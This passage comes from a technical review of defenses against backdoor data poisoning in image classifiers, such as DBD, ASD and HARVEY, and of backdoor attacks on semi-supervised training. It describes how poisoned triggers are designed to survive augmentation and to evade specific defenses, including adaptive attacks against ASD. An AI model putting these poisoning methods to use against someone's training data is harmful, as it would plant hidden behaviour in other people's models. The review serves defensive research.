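| Blended | 11.6% | 99.9% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| Input-aware | 11.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% | 98.2% |

Blended succeeded with ResNet-18 but failed with the much smaller WRN-16-1, although DBD trained the last layer on all the labels in both cases. Training the last layer on false labels therefore can't be the whole cause. The difference probably lies in what the encoder learned about the overlay, which the larger network had more room to represent. The smaller network was hardly a better choice for the defender, since its clean accuracy was only 64% to 71% under DBD, compared with 88% to 91% without a defense.

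On Tiny-ImageNet, the poisoned share was between 19.2% and 19.9% for all five dirty-label attacks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* attributes this failure to the normal classes being hard to learn, which makes the losses of clean and poisoned pictures overlap. But overlap alone would give a share near 10%. A share of almost 20% means the poisoned pictures had lower losses than most clean ones, so the network had probably learned the trigger well.

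Two other results fit the idea that the outcome depends on how strongly the encoder responds. Gao and colleagues designed a trigger to defeat their own method and tested it against DBD with pixel changes of up to 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. The attack succeeded at most 0.8% of the time at the first three strengths and 99.9% of the time at the last.

The other result concerns the Blended version of the attack by Qi and colleagues, which leaves some of the triggered pictures with their correct labels. Sabolić and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 64.9% without a defense and 99.9% with DBD, so the defense made the attack stronger. The feedback in the third stage could explain this. Once the network tends to predict the target class for triggered pictures, the correctly labeled ones have high losses and lose their labels. They then get the target class as their pseudo-label, so training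 on them strengthens the backdoor, which their correct labels had weakened.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible as one step in a longer process. The encoder must first represent the trigger, then the last layer links it to the target class, and the third stage either completes the link or erases it.

### Differences in setup

None of the differences between the experiments accounts for every conflict, but several could contribute.

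Huang and colleagues pretrained SimCLR for 100 epochs in their main experiments, while Gao and colleagues pretrained it for 1,000. Huang's group chose the shorter run because they cared more about keeping the trigger out of the encoder than about making the encoder very good. A longer run gives the encoder more time to learn a faint overlay that recurs in 5% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, though, the two groups' results for BadNets, Blended and WaNet are close, so longer pretraining doesn't always do harm.

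The same poisoning rate also makes a different share of the target class's labels false on each dataset. At 5%, the share is a third on CIFAR-10, about two-thirds on GTSRB for a class of average size, and about 60% on the ImageNet subset, because each class there has only about 1,300 pictures. At 10% on Tiny-ImageNet, the target class has 10,000 false labels and 500 true ones. The linear layer then learns that the target class is by far the most common, which lowers the loss of the false labels before the trigger has any effect. This would make poisoned pictures harder to separate on datasets with many classes, but Sabolić and colleagues found that DBD stopped three of four attacks at 10% on CIFAR-100, where about 91% of the target class's labels are false.

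The target class may matter too. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* used "airplane", which networks recognize more easily than "cat". If the low-loss half has few cats and many airplanes, a false "airplane" label is more likely to end up there. This could explain some of the gap on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate is an unlikely cause there because Huang and colleagues tested rates up to 20%.

The code probably also differs. For WaNet on the ImageNet subset, Gao and colleagues used the grid and strength that Huang and colleagues had chosen, but kept the noise mode on. Without a defense, their attack succeeded 98.9% of the time, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 31.7%. This 67-point difference under the same listed settings makes a disagreement about Blended under a three-stage defense less surprising.

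Chance could also decide cases near the tipping point, since each run starts from a different random encoder. Sabolić and colleagues averaged three runs and report very little variance, which suggests that most of their cases weren't close. None of these papers tracked the poisoned share of the labeled pool from the end of the second stage through every later epoch. For the ImageNet conflict, those figures would show whether the backdoor was already there when fine-tuning began.

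## Updating the split during training

DBD re-ranks the training set after every epoch of its third stage, but the first two stages have already determined how the network responds to the trigger. Gao and colleagues designed ASD to skip the separate pretraining. The defender starts with an untrained network and a labeled pool of a few trusted images, puts the rest in the unlabeled pool, and enlarges the labeled pool as the network improves.

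### From 100 labels to 25,000

On CIFAR-10, training lasts 120 epochs. In each epoch the defender chooses the labeled pool afresh, ignores the labels of all other pictures, and trains the network on both pools with MixMatch. The rule for choosing the pool changes twice:

| Epochs | Labeled pool | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 10 trusted pictures per class, plus the lowest-loss pictures of each class, with 10 more per class every five epochs | 100, rising to about 1,200 |
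| 61 to 90 | The half of the whole set with the lowest losses | 25,000 |
| 91 to 120 | The half of the whole set whose losses fall least in a test described below | 25,000 |

The loss for ranking is SCE, as in DBD.

In the first 60 epochs, every class gets the same number of places in the pool. Without this quota, the pool fills up with the classes the network already recognizes, and Gao and colleagues found that accuracy then collapses. The quota is safe this early because it is so small. If the target class is "cat" and the poisoning rate is 5%, 7,500 pictures are labeled "cat". About 5,000 of them are real cats, and the quota is only about 120. A truck with the trigger could get a place only if the network already classified it confidently as a cat.

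After epoch 60, ASD drops the per-class quota and ranks all the pictures together, because the quota could then force poisoned pictures into the pool. At a 20% poisoning rate, 15,000 pictures have the label "cat", but only 5,000 of them are cats. If the defender kept half of the pictures with each label, 7,500 of those labeled "cat" would go into the pool, and at least 2,500 of them would be poisoned. When Gao and colleagues kept the quota for the second stage, the defense failed against BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate.

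### Finding the hard clean pictures

After 90 epochs, the network fits most clean pictures almost perfectly but still has high losses on the poisoned pictures and some clean ones. Ranking the pictures by loss doesn't separate these clean pictures from the poisoned ones.

ASD separates poisoned pictures from clean ones by how fast a network learns them. At the start of each epoch in the last stage, the defender copies the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole training set with all the original labels, including the false ones. The defender then compares each picture's loss before and after this training and keeps the labels of the half whose losses fell least. The defender discards the copy, so what it learned about the trigger doesn't carry over to the real network.

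Here are three invented pictures, with the same SCE constants as in the earlier example:

| Picture | Given label | Probability of that label, before and after | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | truck | 0.90, 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cat that looks like a dog | cat | 0.05, 0.04 | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Truck with the patch | cat | 0.02, 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

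An unusual cat image and a patched truck image both have high loss, so ranking by loss places them together and both lose their labels. Ranking by the drop in loss separates them. After a copy of the model trains for one epoch, the truck's loss has fallen more than the cat's, because one epoch is enough to learn the patch from 2,500 examples but not to learn the cat's unusual features.

The cat gets into the pool only if its loss falls less than that of many ordinary pictures, because there are 47,500 clean pictures for 25,000 places. The method is therefore sensitive to the copy's settings. When Gao and colleagues trained the copy for more epochs, it learned the hard pictures too, so they dropped out of the pool and clean accuracy fell. When they lowered the learning rate, the losses of easy pictures hardly changed, so easy pictures filled the pool and accuracy fell again. At a 1% poisoning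 rate, updating every layer of the copy shrank the gap between poisoned and clean pictures, and poisoned ones got into the labeled pool. The paper's recommended setting differs between the main text, where the copy updates its last three layers with the Adam optimizer, and the appendix, where it updates half of the encoder and the last layer with plain gradient descent.

The step also works in DBD. Gao and colleagues ran ten epochs of DBD's third stage on CIFAR-10, then switched to this way of choosing labels. The stage took 25 epochs instead of 190, with clean accuracy above 91% and attack success below 4%.

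### Results on six attacks

Gao and colleagues tested ASD against the four standard dirty-label attacks, the label-consistent attack and Refool, a dirty-label attack whose trigger looks like the reflection of another scene in a window. These are averages over the six, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Dataset | No defense | ABL | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
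| GTSRB | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

ASD's highest attack success rate of the 18 was 1.7%, for WaNet on CIFAR-10. DBD's averages were between 17% and 33% because of the four failures described earlier. The comparison favors ABL, since Gao and colleagues searched for its best setting against each attack separately, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. ASD used the same settings throughout, apart from a shorter last stage on GTSRB.

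ASD also kept attack success rates low outside the main tests. On faces, the average was 0.5%. The rate was 2.1% against SSBA, whose trigger differs from picture to picture, and 3.6% against the all-to-all attack, where DBD did better. Across poisoning rates from 1% to 20%, attack success stayed between 0.9% and 3.9%, and the two highest figures came at 1% poisoning. That fits how ASD works, because at 1% the copy has only 500 triggered pictures to learn from and may not learn them within an epoch. With three other network architectures, no attack succeeded more than 4.6% of the time.

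The split is good but imperfect. Gao and colleagues report that the poisoned share of the labeled pool peaked at 1.2% for WaNet and 1.1% for the input-aware attack. In a pool of 25,000 pictures, 1.2% would be 300.

### What each stage contributes

Gao and colleagues also removed the stages one at a time on CIFAR-10, with 20% poisoning for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Without the first stage, the two pools start out nearly random and the defense fails completely. Without the second stage, clean accuracy is lower and attack success is higher. Without the last stage, clean accuracy reaches only about 80%, so the hard pictures matter a lot for accuracy.

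When the pool grew faster than ten pictures per class every five epochs in the first stage, clean accuracy rose sooner, but many poisoned pictures got in. The defense then failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. The choice of semi-supervised method made much less difference. Attack success stayed at or below 2.8% when UDA or ReMixMatch replaced MixMatch.

### How far the trusted pictures can be trusted

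In the first epochs, the trusted pictures are the only ones with labels, so a few bad ones could have a large effect. Gao and colleagues put poisoned pictures among the 100 seeds on CIFAR-10 and measured the attack success rate:

| Poisoned seeds | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
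| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

Three poisoned seeds have little effect, but a fourth breaks the defense against Blended and the label-consistent attack. Clean accuracy stays above 93% in both cases, so the defender would not notice. The defense probably fails this suddenly because of feedback. Once the network has learned the trigger from the seeds, other triggered pictures have the lowest losses among those labeled "cat", so they are added first under the quota for cats.

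Poisoned pictures all have the target label, so if four of the 100 seeds are poisoned, all four are among the ten labeled "cat". If a defender picked those ten at random from the 7,500 pictures labeled "cat", a third of which are poisoned, four or more would be poisoned in 44% of draws. A person who looked at the pictures would easily spot a truck labeled "cat". In the label-consistent attack, however, 25% of the pictures in the class are poisoned and all of them really are cats. A random draw of ten would contain at least four poisoned pictures in 22% of cases, and a check of the labels would find nothing wrong. The defender needs seeds from a trustworthy source because a correctly labeled picture can still be poisoned.

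Using fewer seeds is also risky. With one seed per class, the attack success rate was 99.1% for Blended and 99.7% for WaNet. With five per class, it ranged from 2.4% to 10.4% across the four attacks. The defender's choice of clean pictures had little effect. Over five random choices of 100 seeds, the average attack success rate was about 2% for every attack.

For a defender with no trusted CIFAR-10 pictures, Gao and colleagues used 100 labeled pictures from ImageNet. They trained on these for ten epochs with all of CIFAR-10 as the unlabeled pool, then did the one-epoch fit of the last layer described earlier. The resulting starting network had about 52% clean accuracy. ASD raised this to between 92.1% and 92.9%, with attack success rates between 2.4% and 3.5%.

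### Attacks designed against ASD

An attacker who knows about ASD would want poisoned pictures whose losses behave like those of clean ones. Gao and colleagues tried this with a trigger p that covers the whole picture. The attacker first trains a clean model on the full dataset. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights determines how much a training step lowers the loss, so the attacker looks for a trigger that makes the gradient small. If G(x, y) is the size of the gradient for picture x with label y, the attacker minimizes

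(average of G(x + p, y) over poisoned pictures) − (average of G(x, y) over clean pictures).

This attack succeeded against ASD 0.9% to 1.3% of the time when it could change pixels by up to 4, 8, 16 or 32 out of 255. Without a defense, the strongest version succeeded 99.8% of the time. ABL failed against all but the weakest version.

A second attack searches for a trigger that moves the average feature vector of the poisoned pictures close to that of the target class, so that the network would classify them as "cat" even without labels. It succeeded 1.5% of the time against ASD.

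Gao and colleagues attribute both results to the trigger, which was tuned to the attacker's model and loses its effect on the defender's model as the pools change and that model changes with them. That is plausible, but it also means that these attacks were not very strong. The second term of the formula doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect the trigger. If y is the false label, the first term is small when the clean model already classifies a triggered truck as a cat. The search therefore yields something close to an ordinary adversarial pattern for one model. A more serious attacker would simulate ASD's whole training procedure and choose a trigger that networks learn slowly, since the last stage depends on the copy learning the trigger within one epoch.

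### ASD in a later comparison

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, compared ASD with their own method, PIPD, against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on an ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, ASD's average attack success rate was 1.7%, with 93.0% clean accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, the figures were 3.4% and 84.7%.

Some of these numbers may not be new measurements. The paper's attack success rates for DBD under BadNets, Blended and WaNet match those Huang and colleagues published in 2022 to the second decimal. Its clean accuracies and attack success rates for ASD under BadNets, the input-aware attack and the label-consistent attack match those of Gao and colleagues if one drops the second decimal, even though the target class is different.

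The attacks that the original paper didn't cover are more informative. On CIFAR-10, Trojan, whose trigger is optimized to excite particular neurons, succeeded 0.9% of the time against ASD, and SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays faint wavy stripes, succeeded 0.6% of the time. The patch version of the attack by Qi and colleagues, which leaves some pictures containing the trigger with their correct labels, reached 5.4%. On the ImageNet subset, Blended reached 6.7%, compared with 0.2% in the original paper. ASD prevented a complete backdoor in every case but did not always bring the rate down to around 1%.

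Chen, Wu and Zhou also counted the CIFAR-10 pictures that ASD treats as suspicious. Averaged over seven attacks, ASD removed the labels of 94.7% of the poisoned pictures and 47.7% of the clean ones. The second figure is high because ASD removes half of all labels. Even a perfect split would remove the labels of 22,500 of the 47,500 clean pictures, or 47.4%.

With Refool, ASD left about 377 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures in the labeled pool, yet the attack succeeded only 0.7% of the time. In the face-recognition experiment described in the first section, as few as 50 poisoned pictures were enough for a backdoor. ASD probably did better because the other 2,100 or so triggered pictures stayed in training, mostly with pseudo-labels for what they really show, so the network learned not to associate the trigger with "cat".

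### Looking for the poisoned pictures first

ASD spends 90 epochs learning the clean classes before it uses the speed at which a network learns a trigger. Four other methods use that speed from the start. They let a network learn the backdoor and use it as a detector, as ABL does:

- V&B, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, trains a poisoned network and a clean one side by side.
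- DLP, from Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, trains one network, makes it unlearn the backdoor, and then continues with almost no labels.
- PIPD looks for the parts of a poisoned network that respond to the trigger.
- HARVEY, from *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trains a network until it knows the backdoor and little else.

They differ in what counts as suspicious and in what they do with the suspects:

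| Method | Sign of a poisoned picture | Treatment of suspects |
|---|---|---|
| ASD | High loss at first, and later a large fall in loss within one epoch | Train on them without labels |
| V&B | Confident prediction by the poisoned network | Train on them with weakened pseudo-labels |
| DLP | Confident prediction after ten epochs | Unlearn the top 1%, then train on them without labels |
| PIPD | Strong response in a few channels of the network | Unlearn them |
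| HARVEY | Low loss in a deliberately backdoored network | Leave them out |

None of the four needs trusted pictures.

### Weakening the pseudo-labels with a second network

V&B measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k. This is 0 when a network gives one class a probability of 1, and log 10, or about 2.3, when it gives ten classes equal probability. After one epoch on the whole poisoned set, the first network (the "Victim") is much more confident about triggered pictures than about clean ones. From then on it trains only on the pictures it is confident about, so it gets better at recognizing the trigger and learns little else. The second network (the "Beneficiary") trains on the remaining pictures.

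For the last 100 of 200 epochs, the Beneficiary also trains on the suspects, using pseudo-labels. Zhu and colleagues subtract the Victim's prediction from each pseudo-label and set negative values to 0, to keep a partly backdoored network from labeling triggered pictures "cat". If the Beneficiary wrongly labels a triggered truck "cat" and the Victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, the pseudo-label keeps a weight of only 0.03. If the Beneficiary correctly labels it "truck" and the Victim gives "truck" a probability of 0.01, the weight is 0.99.

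Their ablation on CIFAR-10, at a 10% poisoning rate, shows how little the filter achieves alone. AttentionMix in the second row blends the part of a picture that most activates the network with the same part of another picture. The figures are attack success rates:

| Components | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 2.7% |
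| + AttentionMix | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| + training on suspects with pseudo-labels | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% | 3.3% |
| + weakened pseudo-labels for suspects | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| + weakened labels for the other pictures | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The ordinary pseudo-labels in the third row helped greatly against WaNet and the input-aware attack, but slightly raised the success of the other three attacks. Zhu and colleagues say this increase happens because the Beneficiary still has some of the backdoor and labels a few triggered pictures as the target class. The same feedback can complete a backdoor in DBD's third stage, but here the Victim's veto removes most of it. With all the components, clean accuracy was between 93.9% and 94.4%, within a percentage point of the undefended networks.

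### Unlearning first, then dropping 99% of the labels

In DLP, the defender trains a network normally for ten epochs and sorts all the pictures by entropy. The 1% with the lowest entropy are presumed poisoned, and the 1% with the highest, chosen class by class, are presumed clean. On CIFAR-10, each group has 500 pictures. For the next 20 epochs, the defender raises the loss on the presumed poisoned pictures to break the link between trigger and label. Finally, the defender keeps only the labels of the presumed clean pictures and trains on all the pictures with FixMatch, another semi-supervised method.

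DBD's labeled pool is the half of the pictures that are easiest for its classifier, while DLP's is the few that are hardest for its network. DLP uses hard pictures because its network has already learned the trigger, so an uncertain prediction is a sign that the picture doesn't contain it.

On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from almost 100% after the first stage to at most 0.1% after unlearning, and was at most 0.3% at the end. Clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 71% during unlearning, then recovered to about 92% or 93%. This final accuracy is higher than that of the undefended networks, which were trained with all 50,000 labels, so it is worth checking independently.

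When Ying and Wu skipped the unlearning, the last stage barely reduced the attack success rate, even though almost all the triggered images no longer had labels by then. If the network already has the backdoor, its pseudo-labels preserve the backdoor, as in DBD's third stage. ASD avoids this by never training the real network on the suspicious labels.

### Searching the network's channels

PIPD begins with ABL's loss, which separates pictures that a network learns quickly from the rest. The 1% with the lowest losses form a small poisoned sample and the 20% with the highest losses form a clean one. A convolutional network processes a picture in many channels, each of which responds to some feature. For every channel, Chen, Wu and Zhou calculate

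d = (largest response in the poisoned sample) − (μ + 3σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses in the clean sample. A large d means that some suspicious picture excites the channel far more than clean pictures do. The defender picks the channels with the largest d in each layer, adds up each picture's responses in them, and cuts the resulting scores into a high and a low group. The low group joins the clean sample, and the process repeats eight times with a better estimate of μ and σ each time.

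Repeating the split is essential. At a 20% poisoning rate, one round left enough poisoned pictures in the clean group for BadNets to succeed 99.8% of the time and Blended 98.7%. After three rounds, both succeeded less than 1% of the time. At a 5% rate, PIPD found 99.95% of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. When 80% of the initial poisoned sample was actually clean, PIPD still found at least 99.7% of the poisoned pictures in five attacks, because d uses the largest response instead of the average.

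After sorting the pictures, the defender trains on the clean group and raises the loss on a poisoned picture only while the network still gives it the attacker's label. ABL keeps raising the loss after that point, which damages clean accuracy. With PIPD, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.4% and clean accuracy was 94.5%.

One of the five attacks was the patch version by Qi and colleagues, which had defeated SPECTRE in the original tests. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Chen, Wu and Zhou poisoned 2,500 pictures, and Qi and colleagues had found the attack easier to detect with around 1,000 relabeled pictures than with 150. The same caution applies to ASD's 5.4% against this attack.

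### Training a network to know only the backdoor

HARVEY goes furthest in learning the backdoor on purpose. The defender trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and marks the half of the pictures with the lowest RCE loss as the first suspects. A fresh network then trains on the suspects for ten epochs and unlearns the other pictures for one epoch. The defender uses this network to split the whole set again, keeps the most suspicious half of the new suspects for the next round, and repeats. The split settles after about ten rounds.

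RCE is a constant C times (1 − p_y), and the threshold is C/2, so a picture is suspicious if the network gives its label a probability above one half. A threshold doesn't require a guess about how many pictures are poisoned, whereas DBD and ASD always remove half of the labels. The difference in thresholds also explains why *Two Sides of the Same Coin* gets better results with RCE than with SCE or ordinary cross-entropy, although all three rank the pictures of a given network in the same order. In the ablation, the threshold for cross-entropy was 5, so a picture counted as clean only if its label got a probability below 0.7%. Many clean pictures were therefore treated as suspicious, and clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 84% and 90%. A better threshold might have closed much of the gap, but to tune it the defender would have to know which pictures are poisoned.

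By the last round, the network is so biased toward the target class that it also flags clean pictures of that class as suspicious. The defender therefore runs the flagged pictures through the network from the first round, which still retains some information about ordinary pictures, and returns those with high losses to the clean set. The defender then trains a new network on the clean set in the usual way.

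On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning, this method found at least 98.5% of the poisoned pictures in every attack. It also discarded many clean ones. In the dirty-label attacks, where 5,000 pictures were poisoned, it flagged between about 6,700 and 9,000. Clean accuracy still averaged 93.6%, against 93.7% without a defense, and no attack succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. Protection was similar with the much smaller WRN-16-1, with which DBD did badly, because a small network can learn a trigger even if it struggles to learn the classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the highest attack success rate was 0.5%.

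All four methods work only if the network learns the trigger before it learns the classes. Ying and Wu acknowledge that DLP can hardly stop attacks with several target classes, because the poisoned pictures don't stand out early in training. An all-to-all backdoor also depends on recognizing the picture's true class, so it can't be much easier to learn than the classes.

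## When the unlabeled pool carries the backdoor

DBD, ASD, V&B and DLP remove the labels from suspicious pictures but still train on the pictures. This is harmless as long as the network guesses the true class of a picture that contains the trigger. If it guesses "truck" for a truck with the trigger, for example, training on that pseudo-label weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's target class. But an attacker who expects unlabeled training can choose pictures that the network will assign to the target class.

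### How a guess becomes a label

FixMatch, the semi-supervised method in DLP's last stage, shows the mechanism clearly. The network first classifies a mildly altered copy of each unlabeled picture. If the highest probability is above 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label ŷ. The network then trains on a strongly altered copy s of the same picture, with the loss

L_u = (1/M) Σ −log p_ŷ(s),

where the sum runs over the M pictures in the batch that passed the threshold.

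Suppose the target class is "horse" and the attacker has put a trigger on some pictures of real horses and added them to the unlabeled data. Early in training, the network might give one of these pictures a probability of 0.80 for "horse", which is too low for the picture to affect training. Once the probability reaches 0.97, the picture trains the network as if somebody had labeled it "horse". As in the earlier linear model, the "horse" weights pick up the trigger, and no other class's pictures subtract it.

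Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tracked this process on CIFAR-10 in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*. As training went on, FixMatch assigned the pseudo-label "horse" to more and more of the triggered horses, and the attack success rate rose after a delay.

They also found that dirty-label attacks with a fixed trigger fail completely here, because the pseudo-labels link the trigger to many classes. This independently supports DBD's third stage, at least against attacks that rely on false labels.

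### A trigger that survives the alterations

The attacker in these experiments knows the list of classes and the training algorithm but has none of the training data and can only add unlabeled pictures. Shejwalkar and colleagues first tried older attacks on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned pictures, or 0.2% of the training set. None succeeded more than 16% of the time unless the attacker could also see the labeled data. Small patches often disappeared when the training cropped or covered part of the picture. Triggers built from adversarial noise, which is tuned to mislead a particular network, stopped working once the training altered the pictures.

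They concluded that the attacker should use pictures of the target class, spread the trigger over the whole picture, and repeat its pattern so that any remaining part is enough. Their own trigger is a faint grid of brighter pixels, which changes pixel values on CIFAR-10 by at most 30 out of 255. The attack success rates were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
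| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and STL-10 is a ten-class dataset made for semi-supervised learning. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the data in every case except UDA on CIFAR-10, where 0.1% was enough. MixMatch, which DBD and ASD both use, was the most vulnerable method on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% with or without the attack.

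The attack depends on the network recognizing the target class. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was only 72% on birds and 65% on cats, and the attack was less successful when these were the target classes because fewer poisoned pictures got the correct pseudo-label.

### Adding pictures that are hard to classify

If a network already recognizes the horse in a picture with a trigger, training on that picture does little to teach it the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) therefore made the poisoned pictures harder to recognize. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and poisoned 500 pictures of the target class, or 1% of the training set. They added a small pattern to all four corners of each poisoned picture. They also added adversarial noise to some of them, hiding their normal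 content.

Without noise, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% in supervised training on the same pictures with correct labels. With noise of up to 8 out of 255, the rates were 93.6% and 82.6%. At 32 out of 255, the attack on FixMatch failed, while attacks on supervised training kept improving with stronger noise. In supervised training, a distorted picture of a horse is still labeled "horse". Without labels, the network guesses many different classes for these pictures, so it no longer learns to associate the trigger with "horse".

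Connor and Emanuele saw the same pattern when they blended each target picture with one from another class. The attack worked well when the other picture made up 40% of the blend and failed when it made up 60%. Blending is more realistic because the attacker needs only a few pictures from each class, not a trained network.

The attack's success rate stayed low for much of training and then jumped. When it did, nearly all of the poisoned pictures switched to the target class, including some that the network had confidently assigned to other classes. The easy poisoned pictures create a weak backdoor, which changes the pseudo-labels of the difficult ones, and these then strengthen the backdoor. With cars as the target, 500 plain triggered pictures worked poorly, but replacing 50 of them with strong blends made the attack much more effective.

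Connor and Emanuele describe an earlier attack by Carlini (2021) that uses blended pictures to make a network misclassify one particular picture. The attacker adds a chain of blends between that picture and one the network confidently assigns to the target class, and the pseudo-label spreads along the chain. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to turn this into a backdoor by blending each of ten pictures, in steps, with a copy that carries the trigger. The backdoor didn't reach a high success rate, and they think this is because the blends with a faint trigger contributed little.

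The two groups disagree about how much poison an attacker needs. Connor and Emanuele's attack failed below 0.6%, then leveled off at a high success rate in tests up to 5%. The grid trigger worked at 0.2% but became less effective toward 0.5%, the highest rate tested. The triggers probably explain part of the disagreement, since the grid covers the whole picture and Connor and Emanuele's covers only the corners.

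### One poisoned set split in two

Both groups assume that the labeled pictures are clean, because they are few and somebody has checked them. In DBD, the defender instead splits a single poisoned set into the labeled and unlabeled pools. Neither group tested its attack against DBD or ASD, but Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the grid attack against fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and ABL. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 64% to 89% of the time.

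DBD's procedure suggests that its split into labeled and unlabeled pools would not stop this attack. A triggered picture of a horse, correctly labeled "horse", has a low loss if it looks like other horses, so it goes into the labeled pool and its label reinforces the trigger. If the horse looks unusual, the picture loses its label, but the network may later predict "horse" anyway. The attack would then fail only if something else kept the network from learning the trigger. For example, the blur in SimCLR may keep the encoder from learning a fine grid. But MixMatch alters pictures much more mildly, so the network could still learn the grid in the third stage.

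DBD also uses far more labels than these experiments, 25,000 on CIFAR-10 compared with 4,000 for MixMatch in the grid attack. The extra labels may not help much, because Connor and Emanuele's attack succeeded with 250, 4,000 and 40,000 labels, though they ran each setting only once.

ASD starts from a few trusted labels, so it is closer to the setting these attacks were designed for. Its last stage picks out pictures whose loss falls quickly. If the network already recognizes a horse picture with the trigger, the loss on that picture is low and can't fall much, so the picture would probably keep its label.

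The closest existing test is evidence against this. SIG, the clean-label attack with faint stripes, roughly meets all three conditions for a successful trigger, but it failed against ASD in Chen, Wu and Zhou's comparison. That test covered only one pattern at one strength, so it doesn't settle the question. DBD's good result against the label-consistent attack is less informative because that attack used a 2×2 patch, and small patches can fail anyway. Connor and Emanuele's attack on FixMatch succeeded 1.4% of the time with a 4×4 patch in one corner and 94.5% of the time with an 8×8 patch.

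An attacker facing DBD can also choose the labels, unlike one who only supplies unlabeled data. A picture of a horse with the trigger and the false label "ship" should have a high loss, so DBD should remove its label and then give it the pseudo-label "horse". The attacker could therefore use false labels to get pictures into the unlabeled pool. This follows from the selection rule, but none of these experiments tested it.

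### Self-training on poisoned pictures

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, asked whether training on pseudo-labels can remove a backdoor that a network already has. They trained a network on 20% of CIFAR-10, with 10% of those images poisoned, and the attack succeeded every time. Over several rounds, the network then predicted labels for more images and trained on its most confident predictions, without using the original labels.

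When the network learned only from the other 80% of the data, the attack success rate fell to 0.8% if those pictures were all clean but stayed at 100% if one in ten was poisoned. The network's own predictions preserved the backdoor, as they can in DBD's third stage.

Pal and colleagues then altered the originally labeled pictures strongly before the network guessed their classes, using random crops of half the picture and vertical flips. This made it harder for the network to recognize the trigger. The attack success rates were:

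| Attack and share of unlabeled data poisoned | Plain self-training | With strong alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, gray patch, 1% | 100% | 2.4% |
| BadNets, colored patch, 1% | 100% | 5.0% |
| BadNets, gray patch, 10% | 100% | 75.0% |
| BadNets, colored patch, 10% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Clean-label, 25% of the target class | 98.6% | 44.9% |

Self-training tolerates a small amount of poison in the unlabeled pool, but it failed when many of the pictures were poisoned. This may be because the method guessed the pictures' classes without altering them first. Strong alteration also lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points compared with the starting network.

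A variant closer to DBD did better. Pal and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on all the pictures, sorted the feature vectors of the labeled pictures into ten clusters, and gave each cluster its most common label. They used the clusters to assign the first round of pseudo-labels. The gray-patch attack succeeded only 0.9% of the time, but clean accuracy was just 72%. This result supports starting from label-free features, though the test covers only one attack.

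Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, also found that unlabeled poisoned pictures can help. They started with a backdoored network and 5% of the training data, known to be clean. Training the network's shallow layers to imitate its deepest ones on the clean data cut the average attack success rate from nearly 100% to 4.5%. They then removed the labels from the poisoned data and trained on it with a method like FixMatch, which lowered the rate to 1.9% and raised clean accuracy. The backdoor was already weak when the network began guessing labels, unlike in Pal and colleagues' plain self-training. That probably explains much of the difference in results.

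### Defending the unlabeled pool

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents Backdoor Invalidator, a defense for semi-supervised training. The defense slightly blurs every training picture to damage fine patterns. In the first part of training, the network learns from guesses about which classes a picture does *not* belong to, because ruling out nine classes from a trigger alone is harder than predicting one. Later, the defense blends confidently classified unlabeled pictures with labeled ones, giving the labeled picture more weight, so that the trigger appears with many classes.

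Against the grid on CIFAR-10, with FixMatch and 0.2% poisoning, the parts contributed as follows:

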